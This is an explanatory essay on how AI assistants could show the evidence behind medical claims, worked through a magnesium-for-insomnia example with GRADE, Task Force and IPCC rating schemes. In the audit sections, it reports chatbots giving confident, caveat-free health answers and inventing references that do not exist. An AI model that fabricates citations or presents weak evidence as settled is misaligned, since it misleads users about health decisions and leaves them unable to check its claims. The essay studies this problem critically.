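# How AI assistants should show the evidence behind factual and medical claims

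## Why a chat answer hides how well its claims are supported

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in writing, usually in a chat window. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are among the best known. These programs run on large language models, which learn to predict the next words from huge collections of text, and many also search the web before they answer. People ask them questions they used to type into a search engine, and health is one of the most common subjects. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. The figure for January 2026 was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

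*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose and a quarter use them to diagnose symptoms. Among people who use chatbots for health, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% find it of little or no help.

People judge an answer's helpfulness by how it reads, which doesn't show whether its claims rest on large trials, a plausible idea or very little. A claim's evidential status means how well evidence supports it, what kind of evidence that is, and how much experts agree.

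### From a page of results to a single answer

Someone who types "Will magnesium help me sleep?" into a search engine gets a list of pages, each shown with its site name, address, title, often a date, and a line or two of text. The list might include NCCIH's *In the News*, a page from the US government's research centre for complementary medicine, last updated in January 2024; a 2025 trial report in a medical journal; and Slumber Studios' *Magnesium for sleep*, on the site of a company that produces bedtime stories for adults. Before opening any of them, the reader knows that a public body, a group of researchers and a business wrote them at different times and with different interests, and can see whether the titles disagree.

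These visible signs of where information comes from are source cues. They give a reader much less information than a rating of the evidence would. A search engine does not order its results by the strength of the studies behind them, and in a list of links, a trial of twelve people looks much like a trial of twelve thousand. Still, they give a reader something to reason from and keep each author's claims separate.

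An assistant may draw on the same pages, but it selects points from several of them and rephrases them as one text in a single voice. A researcher's "may" can become "does", and when two pages disagree, the answer may give only one side. Names and dates are lost unless the assistant includes them. Many assistants now attach links, which restore some of these cues, but usually as a small mark that the reader has to click. General-purpose chatbots often give advice without consistently showing source dates, authorship or the evidence for specific claims, according to *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, an August 2026 comparison of chatbot answers about vegetarian and vegan diets.

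Readers could look up what is missing, but few seem to. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 crowd workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. About one in five of those 63 cross-checked what they had read, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The group is small, and people also followed chatbot advice less often than advice from the other sources, so some may not have checked because they did not plan to act. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by volunteers in the United States, found that users asked for evidence in 0.22% of political conversations. Health users may be more careful, but if most of them take the answer as it stands, they can learn how well it is supported only from the answer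 itself.

### One answer about magnesium

Here is an invented reply to the magnesium question, in the manner of a chat assistant:

> Magnesium modestly eases insomnia symptoms in adults who sleep poorly. It works by strengthening the brain's calming GABA signals. Magnesium glycinate is the best form for sleep, ahead of citrate and oxide. For long-standing insomnia, cognitive behavioural therapy is the most effective treatment.

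All four sentences are in the same flat present tense. Their evidential status could hardly differ more.

The claim that magnesium modestly eases insomnia has some backing from randomised trials. In *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep*, Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 155 adults in Germany to 250 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo for four weeks. Scores on a 28-point insomnia questionnaire fell by 3.9 points with magnesium and by 2.3 with the placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 3.3 points, so the result was barely statistically significant. Fatigue, stress and mood did not differ between the groups.

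Other trials add little support for the claim. Mah and Pitre (2021), in *Oral magnesium supplementation for insomnia in older adults*, pooled earlier results and found that people fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner on magnesium, but they rated the quality of the evidence low to very low. Slumber Studios points out that this figure comes from two small trials with 55 people in total, and that the largest trial in the review, with 100 people, found no advantage on its overall sleep score. The company also describes a 2026 review, covering 12 trials, that rated the certainty of the evidence low to very low and concluded that it does not support magnesium as a routine insomnia treatment. The invented answer uses "modestly" to describe the size of the effect but leaves out the doubt about whether the effect is real.

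The sentence about GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells, is speculative, meaning there is some reason to believe it but no adequate test. The words "It works by" present this hypothesis as a fact. Schuster and colleagues cite laboratory work in which magnesium strengthened the activity of GABA receptors, and a study in which rats on a magnesium-poor diet slept badly. These findings are a respectable basis for a hypothesis, but they don't establish why a person sleeps better after taking a capsule. A February 2026 review, *Emerging Perspectives on Platelet-Activating Factor in Relation to Magnesium Levels*, describes the evidence on how magnesium affects sleep as limited.

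There seems to be no evidence that glycinate is better than other forms of magnesium, though this is the claim most likely to decide which bottle the reader buys. Schuster and colleagues compared magnesium bisglycinate, a fuller name for the same compound, only with a placebo, and they list comparisons with citrate and oxide as future work. Slumber Studios looked for a sleep trial that made such a comparison and found none. The claim is therefore unsupported but not refuted, since a trial might yet show that glycinate is better.

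Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia is a structured programme that changes sleep habits and the thoughts that keep people awake. Its status as the treatment that works best for chronic insomnia is a consensus claim, meaning that the relevant experts broadly agree on it. Schuster and colleagues state it as the accepted view, citing a 2021 guideline from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, and add that the therapy reduces the severity of insomnia in up to 60% of patients. The claim about this therapy is the best supported in the answer, but it comes last and its wording doesn't distinguish it from the advice on glycinate.

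### Five things an answer could show

An assistant could attach several easily confused kinds of information to each of those sentences. *Certainty of evidence* is how sure we can be, given the whole body of studies, that the true effect is close to the estimate. Medicine has formal methods for rating it, and GRADE is the most widely used. *Consensus* is broad agreement among the relevant experts. Strong evidence tends to produce agreement, but experts can also agree on advice backed by weak evidence, for instance because a treatment is cheap and does little harm.

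*Source identity* is who published the information, where and when. Readers use it to judge how certain a claim is, which is risky, as the magnesium pages show. Slumber Studios has a commercial interest in sleep, yet its blog gives the 17-minute figure with the same low rating that Mah and Pitre gave it. Meanwhile, an effect that barely differs from zero seems more credible because it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

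*Citation support* is whether the cited page states or implies the sentence that cites it. An assistant could link to the German trial after claiming that glycinate works better than citrate. The reader would find a real randomised trial of glycinate for sleep, published in a journal, but it would not support the claim. Sometimes the cited page does contain the sentence word for word, but the only study behind it had a dozen volunteers.

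*Model confidence* is the probability a model gives, in numbers or words, that its own statement is correct. It is separate from how strong the underlying evidence is. A model could rightly be 95% confident that "the evidence for magnesium in insomnia is weak", but a reader who saw only "95% confident" beside an answer about magnesium might take it as a recommendation. A model can also be unsure whether it has correctly recalled a dose that large trials settled long ago.

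### The BMJ Open audit

In April 2026, the medical journal BMJ Open published an audit by Nicholas Tiller and six colleagues of five chatbots' answers to health questions. They asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each, for a total of 250 answers. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, with ten on each subject. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, gives examples of the questions: "Does 5G cause cancer?", "Is the carnivore diet healthy?" and "Which supplements are best for overall health?"

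Two experts in each subject rated the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Under criteria set in advance, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm, according to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a release from the study's publisher, BMJ Group. The raters scored accuracy and completeness, and they checked for false balance, which means presenting scientific and unscientific claims as equally credible. HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* (2026) describes the somewhat problematic answers as lacking full context, so much of what the raters objected to was missing information.

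The raters judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. Open-ended questions, which typically called for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, though epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026) reports that the raters still found problems in 22% of the vaccine answers and 26% of the cancer answers. The chatbots did worst on nutrition, which includes the magnesium question.

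Differences between the five products were not significant overall. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* puts the problematic share at 58% for Grok, 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. (The publisher's release applies Grok's 58% to highly problematic answers alone, which is hard to square with five products of broadly similar quality.)

The chatbots wrote with consistent confidence and few caveats, so their good and bad answers sounded alike. They declined to answer only twice in 250 questions; both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and on alternative cancer treatments. When the researchers asked for scientific references, the median completeness score was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list, partly because some of the references did not exist. Readers would often have been unable to check an answer through its references.

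The 50% figure may overstate how often ordinary users meet a problematic answer, as Tiller and colleagues acknowledge, because they wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. They also ran the test in February 2025, on versions that the companies have since replaced. Hedrih lists these as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, the last of which dates from November 2022. By July 2026, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5 Instant to free users and GPT-5.6 Sol to paying ones. Although the audit is good evidence of how the older versions answered such questions, it is a poor guide to the error rate of an assistant today.

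Studies of later versions suggest that accuracy has improved faster than the display of evidence, although they cover narrow topics and their questions differ from the audit's. A November 2026 study of answers about a wrist injury criticizes transparency in its title, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*. In that study, 8 of 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. None of the eight came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and no answer met the criterion for potential harm.

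*Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy* (July 2026) reports a similar gap. Nine experts gave the older ChatGPT-4o an average of 8.9 for scientific accuracy and 4.5 for source attribution. Versions newer than those in the audit still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (August 2026) reports fabrication rates of 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2's references and 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids some false references but leaves readers with no sources to check for those answers.

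## How medicine grades the certainty of evidence

Most treatments have several studies behind them, which vary in quality and don't fully agree, so someone has to judge how far to trust the combined results. Medicine's main method for this is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organisations have endorsed or adopted it, according to *An overview of the GRADE approach and a peek at the future*. They include the World Health Organization and Cochrane, an international network that publishes reviews of medical research. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that GRADE's developers had spread the guidance across so many papers over 20 years that in 2025 they rewrote the essentials as a short series called Core GRADE.

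### From a question to a grade

Raters start with a question narrow enough to have one answer. *Core GRADE 1*, the first article in the series, breaks such a question into a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For example, "Does magnesium help sleep?" is too broad, but "Among adults over 55 with insomnia, does oral magnesium shorten the time it takes to fall asleep, compared with a placebo?" is specific enough. Raters grade each outcome separately because there can be excellent evidence that a drug relieves pain and almost none on whether it harms the liver.

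They then gather every study that addresses the question, normally through a systematic review, which searches the literature by an explicit method. The study design sets the starting level. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, start randomised trials at high and other studies of treatments at low. Random allocation makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, whereas people who choose a treatment tend to differ from people who don't. Stadie, Heinzer and Marques-Vidal (2026), in *Magnesium supplements, sleep quality, and nocturnal leg cramps*, compared people in a Swiss cohort who said they took magnesium with people who said they didn't. Some people take magnesium because they sleep badly, so the users in a comparison like this could be the worse sleepers even if the capsules helped. Recruiting more people would not remove that problem. (Rules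 on the starting level vary a little. NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, the guidance of Australia's medical research council, starts non-randomised trials at high as well, and only observational studies at low.)

Raters can then lower the grade for five reasons. *Risk of bias* means that flaws in how researchers ran the studies may have distorted the results, as when participants could guess which pill they were taking. *Inconsistency* means that results differ between studies more than chance would explain. *Indirectness* means that the studies addressed a somewhat different question, for example by enrolling younger patients or using a laboratory measurement instead of something patients feel.

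*Imprecision* concerns the width of the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* advises raters to consider whether a sensible clinical decision would change between the two ends of the interval. If it would, certainty is lower. Raters may also mark down an estimate that comes from only one or two small studies. *Publication bias* is the risk that studies with disappointing results were never published, and *Core GRADE 4* treats a set of small, industry-funded studies as grounds for suspecting it. Each reason can lower the rating by one or two levels, to a minimum of very low.

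Raters can also raise a grade, though they seldom do, and mostly for observational studies. One reason is a very large effect, which hidden differences between groups are unlikely to produce. Another is a dose-response gradient, where the effect grows with exposure. The third is that any remaining bias probably made the effect look smaller. For example, if the sicker patients got the treatment and still did better, the true benefit is probably larger than the measured one.

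The result is one of four levels. *Very low* means that the estimate of a treatment's effect is unreliable, not that the treatment fails. A review of exercise after stroke, *The Effectiveness of Therapeutic Exercise Interventions With Virtual Reality*, quotes the definitions in full. An overview of cannabis research, *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, gives the wording for each level when a treatment lowers a risk.

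| Certainty | Meaning | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate | "reduces the risk" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different | "probably reduces the risk" |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different from the estimate | "may reduce the risk" |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate | "the effects are very uncertain" |

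"May" has a fixed meaning in this vocabulary, but not in ordinary prose or most chat answers. Experiments can test whether readers notice the difference between "probably" and "may."

### Magnesium, step by step

The newest systematic review of magnesium for sleep, from 2026, covers 12 placebo-controlled trials. Its lead author, Adrian Lopresti, is also an author of the German bisglycinate trial. Nicolle (2026), in *Magnesium and sleep*, quotes him as saying the review "doesn’t establish that magnesium is ineffective". According to Slumber Studios, the trials differed too much in participants, form, dose, duration and measurements for the reviewers to pool them. There is therefore no single estimate to grade. The older review by Mah and Pitre, *Oral magnesium supplementation for insomnia in older adults*, is the better worked example because it has a single estimate and they published their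 reasons for every deduction.

Mah and Pitre asked whether oral magnesium helps older adults with insomnia, compared with placebo or no treatment. They searched up to October 2020, found 152 records and included three trials covering 151 people. Only two of those trials measured how long people took to fall asleep. In the Iranian trial, people aged 60 to 75 took 500 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo for eight weeks and kept a sleep log. In the German trial, 12 healthy volunteers took magnesium and placebo in separate 20-day periods, and the researchers recorded their sleep with electrodes on the scalp. The 17-minute figure comes from pooling the data from these two trials, which covered 55 people. The exact estimate was 17.4 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.4 to 27.3.

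Both studies are randomised trials, so the grade starts at high.

Mah and Pitre lowered the grade by one level, to moderate, for risk of bias. Each trial report used the term "double-blind", but none explained how the researchers generated the random sequence, concealed it from the people enrolling participants, or maintained the blinding. The German report also left out the participants' characteristics at the start of the trial, so readers can't check whether the comparison was fair.

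They lowered the certainty another level, to low, for imprecision, because there were only two studies, 55 people and a wide confidence interval. The width matters because someone might well take a pill every night to save 27 minutes but not to save seven.

They did not lower the grade for inconsistency or indirectness on this outcome. They had too few trials to check for publication bias with a funnel plot, the usual method, which looks for missing small studies with poor results. The final grade is low, and the matching sentence would be: "Magnesium may shorten the time that older adults with insomnia take to fall asleep."

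The p-value for this result was very low, at 0.0006, but a p-value accounts only for chance. It is calculated on the assumption that the trials were sound, which can't be confirmed here because details about randomisation are missing.

Mah and Pitre graded other outcomes in the same way, and the results point in different directions.

| Outcome | People (trials) | Result | Rated down for | Certainty |
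|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fall asleep | 55 (2) | 17.4 minutes shorter with magnesium | Risk of bias, imprecision | Low |
| Total sleep time | 55 (2) | 16.1 minutes longer with magnesium; interval from 6.0 shorter to 38.1 longer | Risk of bias, imprecision | Low |
| Insomnia Severity Index, 0 to 28 | 43 (1) | Fell 2.4 points with magnesium, 0.5 with placebo | Risk of bias, imprecision | Low |
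| Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index, 0 to 21 | 96 (1) | Fell 3.4 points with magnesium, 4.1 with placebo | Risk of bias, imprecision | Low |
| Deep (slow-wave) sleep | 12 (1) | Rose 16.5 minutes with magnesium, 10.1 with placebo | Risk of bias, imprecision, indirectness | Very low |

Lower scores mean better sleep on both questionnaires, so the Iranian trial favoured magnesium on one and the larger American trial slightly favoured the placebo on the other. An answer that quotes only the 17 minutes gives only the result that looks best for magnesium.

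The grade applies to the question that Mah and Pitre asked, and doesn't necessarily apply to another person's question. The Iranian researchers excluded anyone who got more than 75% of the recommended magnesium from food, and the trials in the review used magnesium oxide and citrate. If a well-fed 30-year-old asked about glycinate, a careful rater would probably lower the grade another level for indirectness. The German trial of 2025 fits that person better, but its result was barely significant. Two other recent trials, of a branded form called magnesium L-threonate, raise further doubts. According to Slumber Studios, one group improved on several wearable sleep scores, while the other didn't improve on any wearable measure. Supplement companies funded both trials.

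### Certainty, size and advice

A certainty grade describes how confident researchers are in an estimate, regardless of its size. Seventeen minutes is the size of the effect, and "low" is the confidence in it. Researchers can be highly certain of a tiny benefit or very uncertain of a huge one, so "high certainty" does not mean that a treatment works well.

*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* describes how guideline panels take the certainty ratings for each outcome, then use a different process to reach a recommendation by considering all the outcomes together. Certainty also has a slightly different meaning in a guideline. According to GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook*, it is how sure one can be that the estimate is good enough to support a recommendation.

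Papers on magnesium for insomnia give different advice despite largely agreeing about the evidence. Mah and Pitre called the literature too poor for doctors to make well-informed recommendations, but wrote that the trials may support magnesium for insomnia symptoms because it is inexpensive and easy to get. Benjaminsen (2026), in *Magnesio para el manejo del insomnio en adultos mayores*, accepts the low to very low certainty rating and still considers magnesium a valid option to discuss with patients, especially those who decline other treatments. Lopresti gives similar certainty ratings but doesn't recommend magnesium as a routine treatment. They differ on how much evidence a doctor should need before recommending a cheap pill.

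The favourable advice also depends on magnesium being safe, but the trials provide little evidence on this. Mah and Pitre's table has no data on adverse events, and their text mentions only that all participants in the small German trial had soft stools. They suggest doses of under 1 g up to three times a day, while Slumber Studios points out that the US upper limit for magnesium from supplements and medicines is 350 mg a day. This weakens the argument that magnesium is worth trying despite low-certainty evidence because it is harmless, at least at the doses in the trials.

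### The Task Force's letters

Some bodies combine the certainty of the evidence and the size of the effect in one symbol. The best-known example in the United States is the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that assesses screening, counselling and preventive medicines for people without symptoms. Its letter grades determine which preventive services most insurers must by law cover at no charge to the patient (AcademyHealth, 2026, *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*). In November 2026 the panel held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025, with eight new members.

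The Task Force estimates the net benefit of a service, meaning its benefits minus its harms, and judges how certain that estimate is. It then uses a grid to assign a letter grade based on both.

| Certainty of net benefit | Substantial benefit | Moderate | Small | Zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

The Task Force recommends offering services graded A or B, recommends offering those graded C to selected patients, and discourages those graded D. It grades a service I when the evidence is insufficient, and makes no recommendation for or against it.

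The Task Force's letters reflect both the certainty of the evidence and the size of the benefit, so they are easy to misread as grades of the evidence alone. The Task Force can give a C when it is highly certain that the benefit is small, and a D can rest on evidence as strong as that behind an A. A B may mean high certainty of a moderate benefit or moderate certainty of a substantial one, and a reader can't tell which from the letter alone. The grade for the same service can also differ from person to person. Colorectal cancer screening, for example, has a B for ages 45 to 49, an A for 50 to 75 and a C above that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force*.

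Other systems use the same letters differently. Kaipainen (2026), in an evidence summary for a Finnish guideline, assigns "level of evidence C" to melatonin, vitamin D and several other supplements for sleep. The C there describes limited evidence from small, short and inconsistent trials. Readers would learn little from "grade C" beside a claim unless the assistant also named the grading system.

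### Hard cases

A claim backed by a randomised trial can still have very low certainty, although people often use "tested in a randomised trial" to mean "well supported". The deep-sleep row in Mah and Pitre's table is an example. A randomised, placebo-controlled, double-blind trial found more deep sleep with magnesium, but it had 12 participants and unclear randomisation. Deep sleep is also a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, and Mah and Pitre found limited evidence that more of it relieves insomnia. They lowered the certainty rating by three levels, to very low.

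Smoking is the opposite case. No one has randomly assigned people to smoke for decades, so the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in people is observational and would start at low. Richard Doll and colleagues followed more than 34,000 male British doctors from 1951 to 2001. Each year, lung cancer killed about 17 in every 100,000 lifelong non-smokers and about 249 in every 100,000 current smokers, roughly 15 times as many. Among men who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, the rate was above 400. By GRADE's usual thresholds, a doubling of risk counts as a large effect and can raise the grade one level, and a fivefold increase can raise it two. The evidence on smoking rises above low because the effect is far larger than both thresholds and grows with the dose.

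A simple calculation supports that upgrade. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a hidden trait, perhaps genetic, might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that to explain all of a 15-fold difference in risk, such a trait would have to be at least 15 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody has found one that is. A hidden trait could much more easily explain a risk ratio of 1.2, which is why most findings from observational studies of diet stay rated as low certainty. No randomised trial has shown that smoking causes lung cancer, but telling readers only that would badly mislead them about how certain the link is.

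Evidence can also give good reason to think that a treatment has no useful effect. A Cochrane review of magnesium for muscle cramps included five trials in people, mostly older adults, whose cramps had no known cause. The reviewers judged only one of the five to be at high risk of bias. About the same proportion of people had their cramps fall by at least a quarter with magnesium as with placebo (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.29), and the reviewers rated the certainty of this result high. They rated the certainty moderate for the average number of cramps a week. A doctor can therefore tell such a patient with some confidence that magnesium is unlikely to help the cramps. Nobody can yet say the same about insomnia, because the trial results are compatible with both a useful effect and none. An assistant that answers both questions with "there is no strong evidence that magnesium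 helps" leaves out this difference.

Doctors have also used some treatments with confidence until a trial showed them to be harmful. In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs such as encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. Extra beats predict sudden death, and the drugs suppress them, so doctors expected the treatment to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already reduced. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

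A GRADE rating made beforehand would have separated two claims that doctors treated as one. There was strong evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but the evidence that they prevented deaths was indirect because it relied on a surrogate outcome. A rater would have marked it down for the same reason that Mah and Pitre marked down the evidence on deep sleep. The profession still broadly accepted the practice.

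Such reversals are not rare. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in the New England Journal of Medicine and found 363 that tested an established practice. About 40% contradicted the practice and 38% confirmed it. This suggests that routine use of a treatment is weak evidence that it works. The 40% figure is not an estimate of how much of medicine is wrong, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and editors at a leading journal have reason to prefer surprising results.

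### Do raters agree?

Every step in the magnesium grading involved judgement. Another rater might have taken off two levels for the missing details about randomisation, or one for the Iranian trial's restricted diets. Critics argue that a method with this much latitude makes opinion look like measurement. One letter to the BMJ about *Why Core GRADE is needed* complains that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies instead of examining them rigorously.

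Data on how often raters agree give the objection some support. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review from May 2026, one reviewer graded evidence alongside each of three colleagues. The kappas for GRADE were 0.5, 0.75 and 1.00. On a structured checklist for the quality of reviews, the same pairs reached 0.88, 0.88 and 1.00. Trained people working on one project with the same instructions therefore ranged from moderate to perfect agreement on certainty, and they agreed more closely overall on the checklist. Three pairs is a small sample, and teams that publish their kappas may be more careful than most.

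In *From the Trenches* (2012), Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues had two reviewers independently grade 29 comparisons from three systematic reviews. Agreement varied considerably between the reasons for rating down, and imprecision caused the most uncertainty. *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, a November 2026 overview, did not rely on the GRADE ratings in the reviews it collected, because stringency might differ between reviews, and regraded everything. If an assistant copies grades from published reviews, a "low" from a strict team may describe quite different evidence from a "low" from a lenient one.

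It is fairer, though, to compare GRADE with how well raters agree when they have no method. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013), students and members of the GRADE Working Group judged the same evidence first without GRADE and then with it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, reliability rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7. Some of the researchers had helped to develop GRADE, so an independent repeat would be stronger evidence, but the gain is large.

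Teams can increase agreement between raters by fixing numerical rules. *Effects of Pilates Programs on Body Composition, Flexibility, Muscular Strength, Balance*, a 2026 review, took off a level for imprecision if the confidence interval crossed the line of no effect, which was one of its criteria. Two people will seldom disagree about whether an interval crosses a line. But the interval for a treatment that does nothing will nearly always cross it, however many people take part, so under this rule hardly any finding of "no effect" could reach high certainty. BMJ Best Practice's test is whether a decision would change between the two ends of the interval, which avoids this problem but requires more judgement. *Rating Certainty of the Evidence*, a textbook chapter, similarly advises raters to be conservative about marking down for risk of bias in close calls.

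GRADE's defenders mostly promise that raters will show their reasons, not that they will agree. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* requires users, at a minimum, to describe clearly the evidence they assessed and the methods they used to find and appraise it. If one rater arrives at "low" and another at "very low", they can then find the step where they disagreed. This is a good defence, but it helps only people who can see the reasons. Someone who gets only the word "low" in a chat answer has to take the judgement on trust.

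When a review publishes the reasoning behind its grade, readers can check it, as the magnesium review shows. For the time to fall asleep, Mah and Pitre report an I², a measure of how much trials disagree beyond chance, of 0% and a p-value of 0.05 for the related chi-squared test. These figures cannot both be right, because with only two trials a p-value of 0.05 would put I² at about 74%. The 0.05 is probably the test statistic, printed as a p-value by mistake, in which case the trials agreed well and the grade does not need to change. If it really is the p-value, a rater who followed the Pilates review's rule of deducting a level when I² exceeds 50% would have graded the certainty of the evidence as very low.

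## Consensus, speculation and claims with no support

A GRADE rating describes the studies behind a claim. It doesn't cover whether the experts who have read them agree. Consensus often accompanies strong evidence, but each can occur without the other.

First aid for choking is an example of agreement on weak evidence. Resuscitation councils in many countries teach back blows and abdominal thrusts, although the evidence consists mostly of case reports and the international committee that advises the councils rates its certainty very low. Stronger evidence is hard to get because nobody will run a trial that leaves half the choking people without help. Heart specialists also often agree on treatments with weak evidence. In 2019 Alexander Fanaroff and colleagues reviewed 2,930 recommendations in US cardiology guidelines and found that 8.5% had the top level of evidence, which requires randomised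 trials, while 41.5% had the bottom level, which relies largely on expert opinion.

Experts can also disagree when the evidence is strong. A Cochrane review found high-certainty evidence that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches or gum do, with about three or four more quitting in every hundred. British health authorities recommend e-cigarettes to smokers who want to stop, but the World Health Organization (WHO) does not. In 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force called the evidence insufficient. Much of the dispute concerns things the trials didn't measure, such as how many teenagers take up vaping.

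Agreement counts for more when experts reached it independently. Most doctors once agreed on the heart-rhythm drugs that later proved deadly, but they had all reasoned from the same surrogate outcome. The meaning of an agreement figure also depends on what was counted. The well-known figure of 97% agreement on climate change comes partly from a 2013 study that counted papers, though people often quote it as a count of scientists. John Cook and colleagues read 11,944 abstracts of climate papers. About a third took a position on the cause of global warming, and 97% of those attributed it to human activity.

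### The climate panel's scheme

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, asks its authors to judge evidence and agreement separately. Its 2010 guidance uses four scales.

| Scale | What the authors judge | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The type, amount, quality and consistency of the research | Limited, medium, robust |
| Agreement | How far the scientific findings and interpretations concur | Low, medium, high |
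| Confidence | How likely the finding is to be valid, given the evidence and the agreement | Very low, low, medium, high, very high |
| Likelihood | The probability of an outcome | From exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) to virtually certain (99–100%) |

Under the guidance, writers first rate the evidence and the agreement, then derive their confidence from the two. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high, and lowest when the evidence is limited and agreement is low. The guidance has no formula for combinations in between, so writers have to justify their choice. If the research allows it, they add a likelihood. Unless they state otherwise, a likelihood term also means that their confidence is high or very high.

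Confidence and likelihood are easy to confuse, but a person can be very confident that a fair die has only a one-in-six chance of landing on four. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report rates it likely, meaning a probability of at least 66%, that the share of tropical cyclones reaching the strongest categories has grown over four decades. It assigns low confidence to any longer trend in the total number of cyclones. It also includes a warning, labelled "low confidence", that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 cannot be ruled out under very high emissions. Without the label, a reader could mistake a poorly understood possibility for a forecast.

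On these scales, the advice on choking has limited evidence and high agreement. The advice to switch to e-cigarettes has robust evidence and, at best, medium agreement. An assistant that reported only one of the two ratings would mislead readers about one of these cases.

The scheme's two scales overlap, because consistency between studies counts towards the evidence rating and also tends to raise agreement. "Medium confidence" can describe either good evidence that experts dispute or thin evidence that they accept, so the label loses the distinction between evidence and agreement. Readers also often take the likelihood words to mean something other than their official percentages.

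### Speculative, unsupported and refuted claims

Research can move a claim from one category to another. In the 1980s, scientists knew that people who ate more food rich in beta-carotene got less lung cancer, and that beta-carotene is an antioxidant, which suggested a possible mechanism. The claim that beta-carotene pills protect smokers was therefore speculative. Researchers in Finland then gave the pills or a placebo to 29,133 male smokers, and in 1994 they reported 18% more lung cancer among the men who took beta-carotene. The claim is now refuted because good evidence contradicts it.

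Telling speculative claims from unsupported ones, such as the claim about magnesium glycinate, takes some judgement, because a seller can nearly always think of a mechanism. A claim should be called speculative only if there is specific evidence for it, such as an animal study or a measured effect on a related condition, and a good answer would say what that evidence is.

"There is no evidence that it works" can mean that nobody has tested the treatment properly or, as with magnesium for cramps, that researchers have tested it in good studies and found no effect. The second is evidence that the treatment doesn't work, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the studies were to detect a real effect.

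Suppose someone thinks a treatment has a 50% chance of working. A large trial, which would detect a real effect 90% of the time, finds no effect. If a useless treatment would appear to work in 5% of such trials, the chance that this one works falls to about 10%. After a small trial that would detect a real effect only 20% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 46%.

A study can show that any effect is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children to see whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine raised the risk of autism. The risk among vaccinated children was 0.93 times that among unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. About 1% of the children received an autism diagnosis, so the top of that interval corresponds to roughly two extra cases per 10,000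 vaccinated children, while the best estimate is slightly fewer cases than among unvaccinated children. For a parent's purposes, the claim that MMR causes autism is refuted.

### How often good studies are missing

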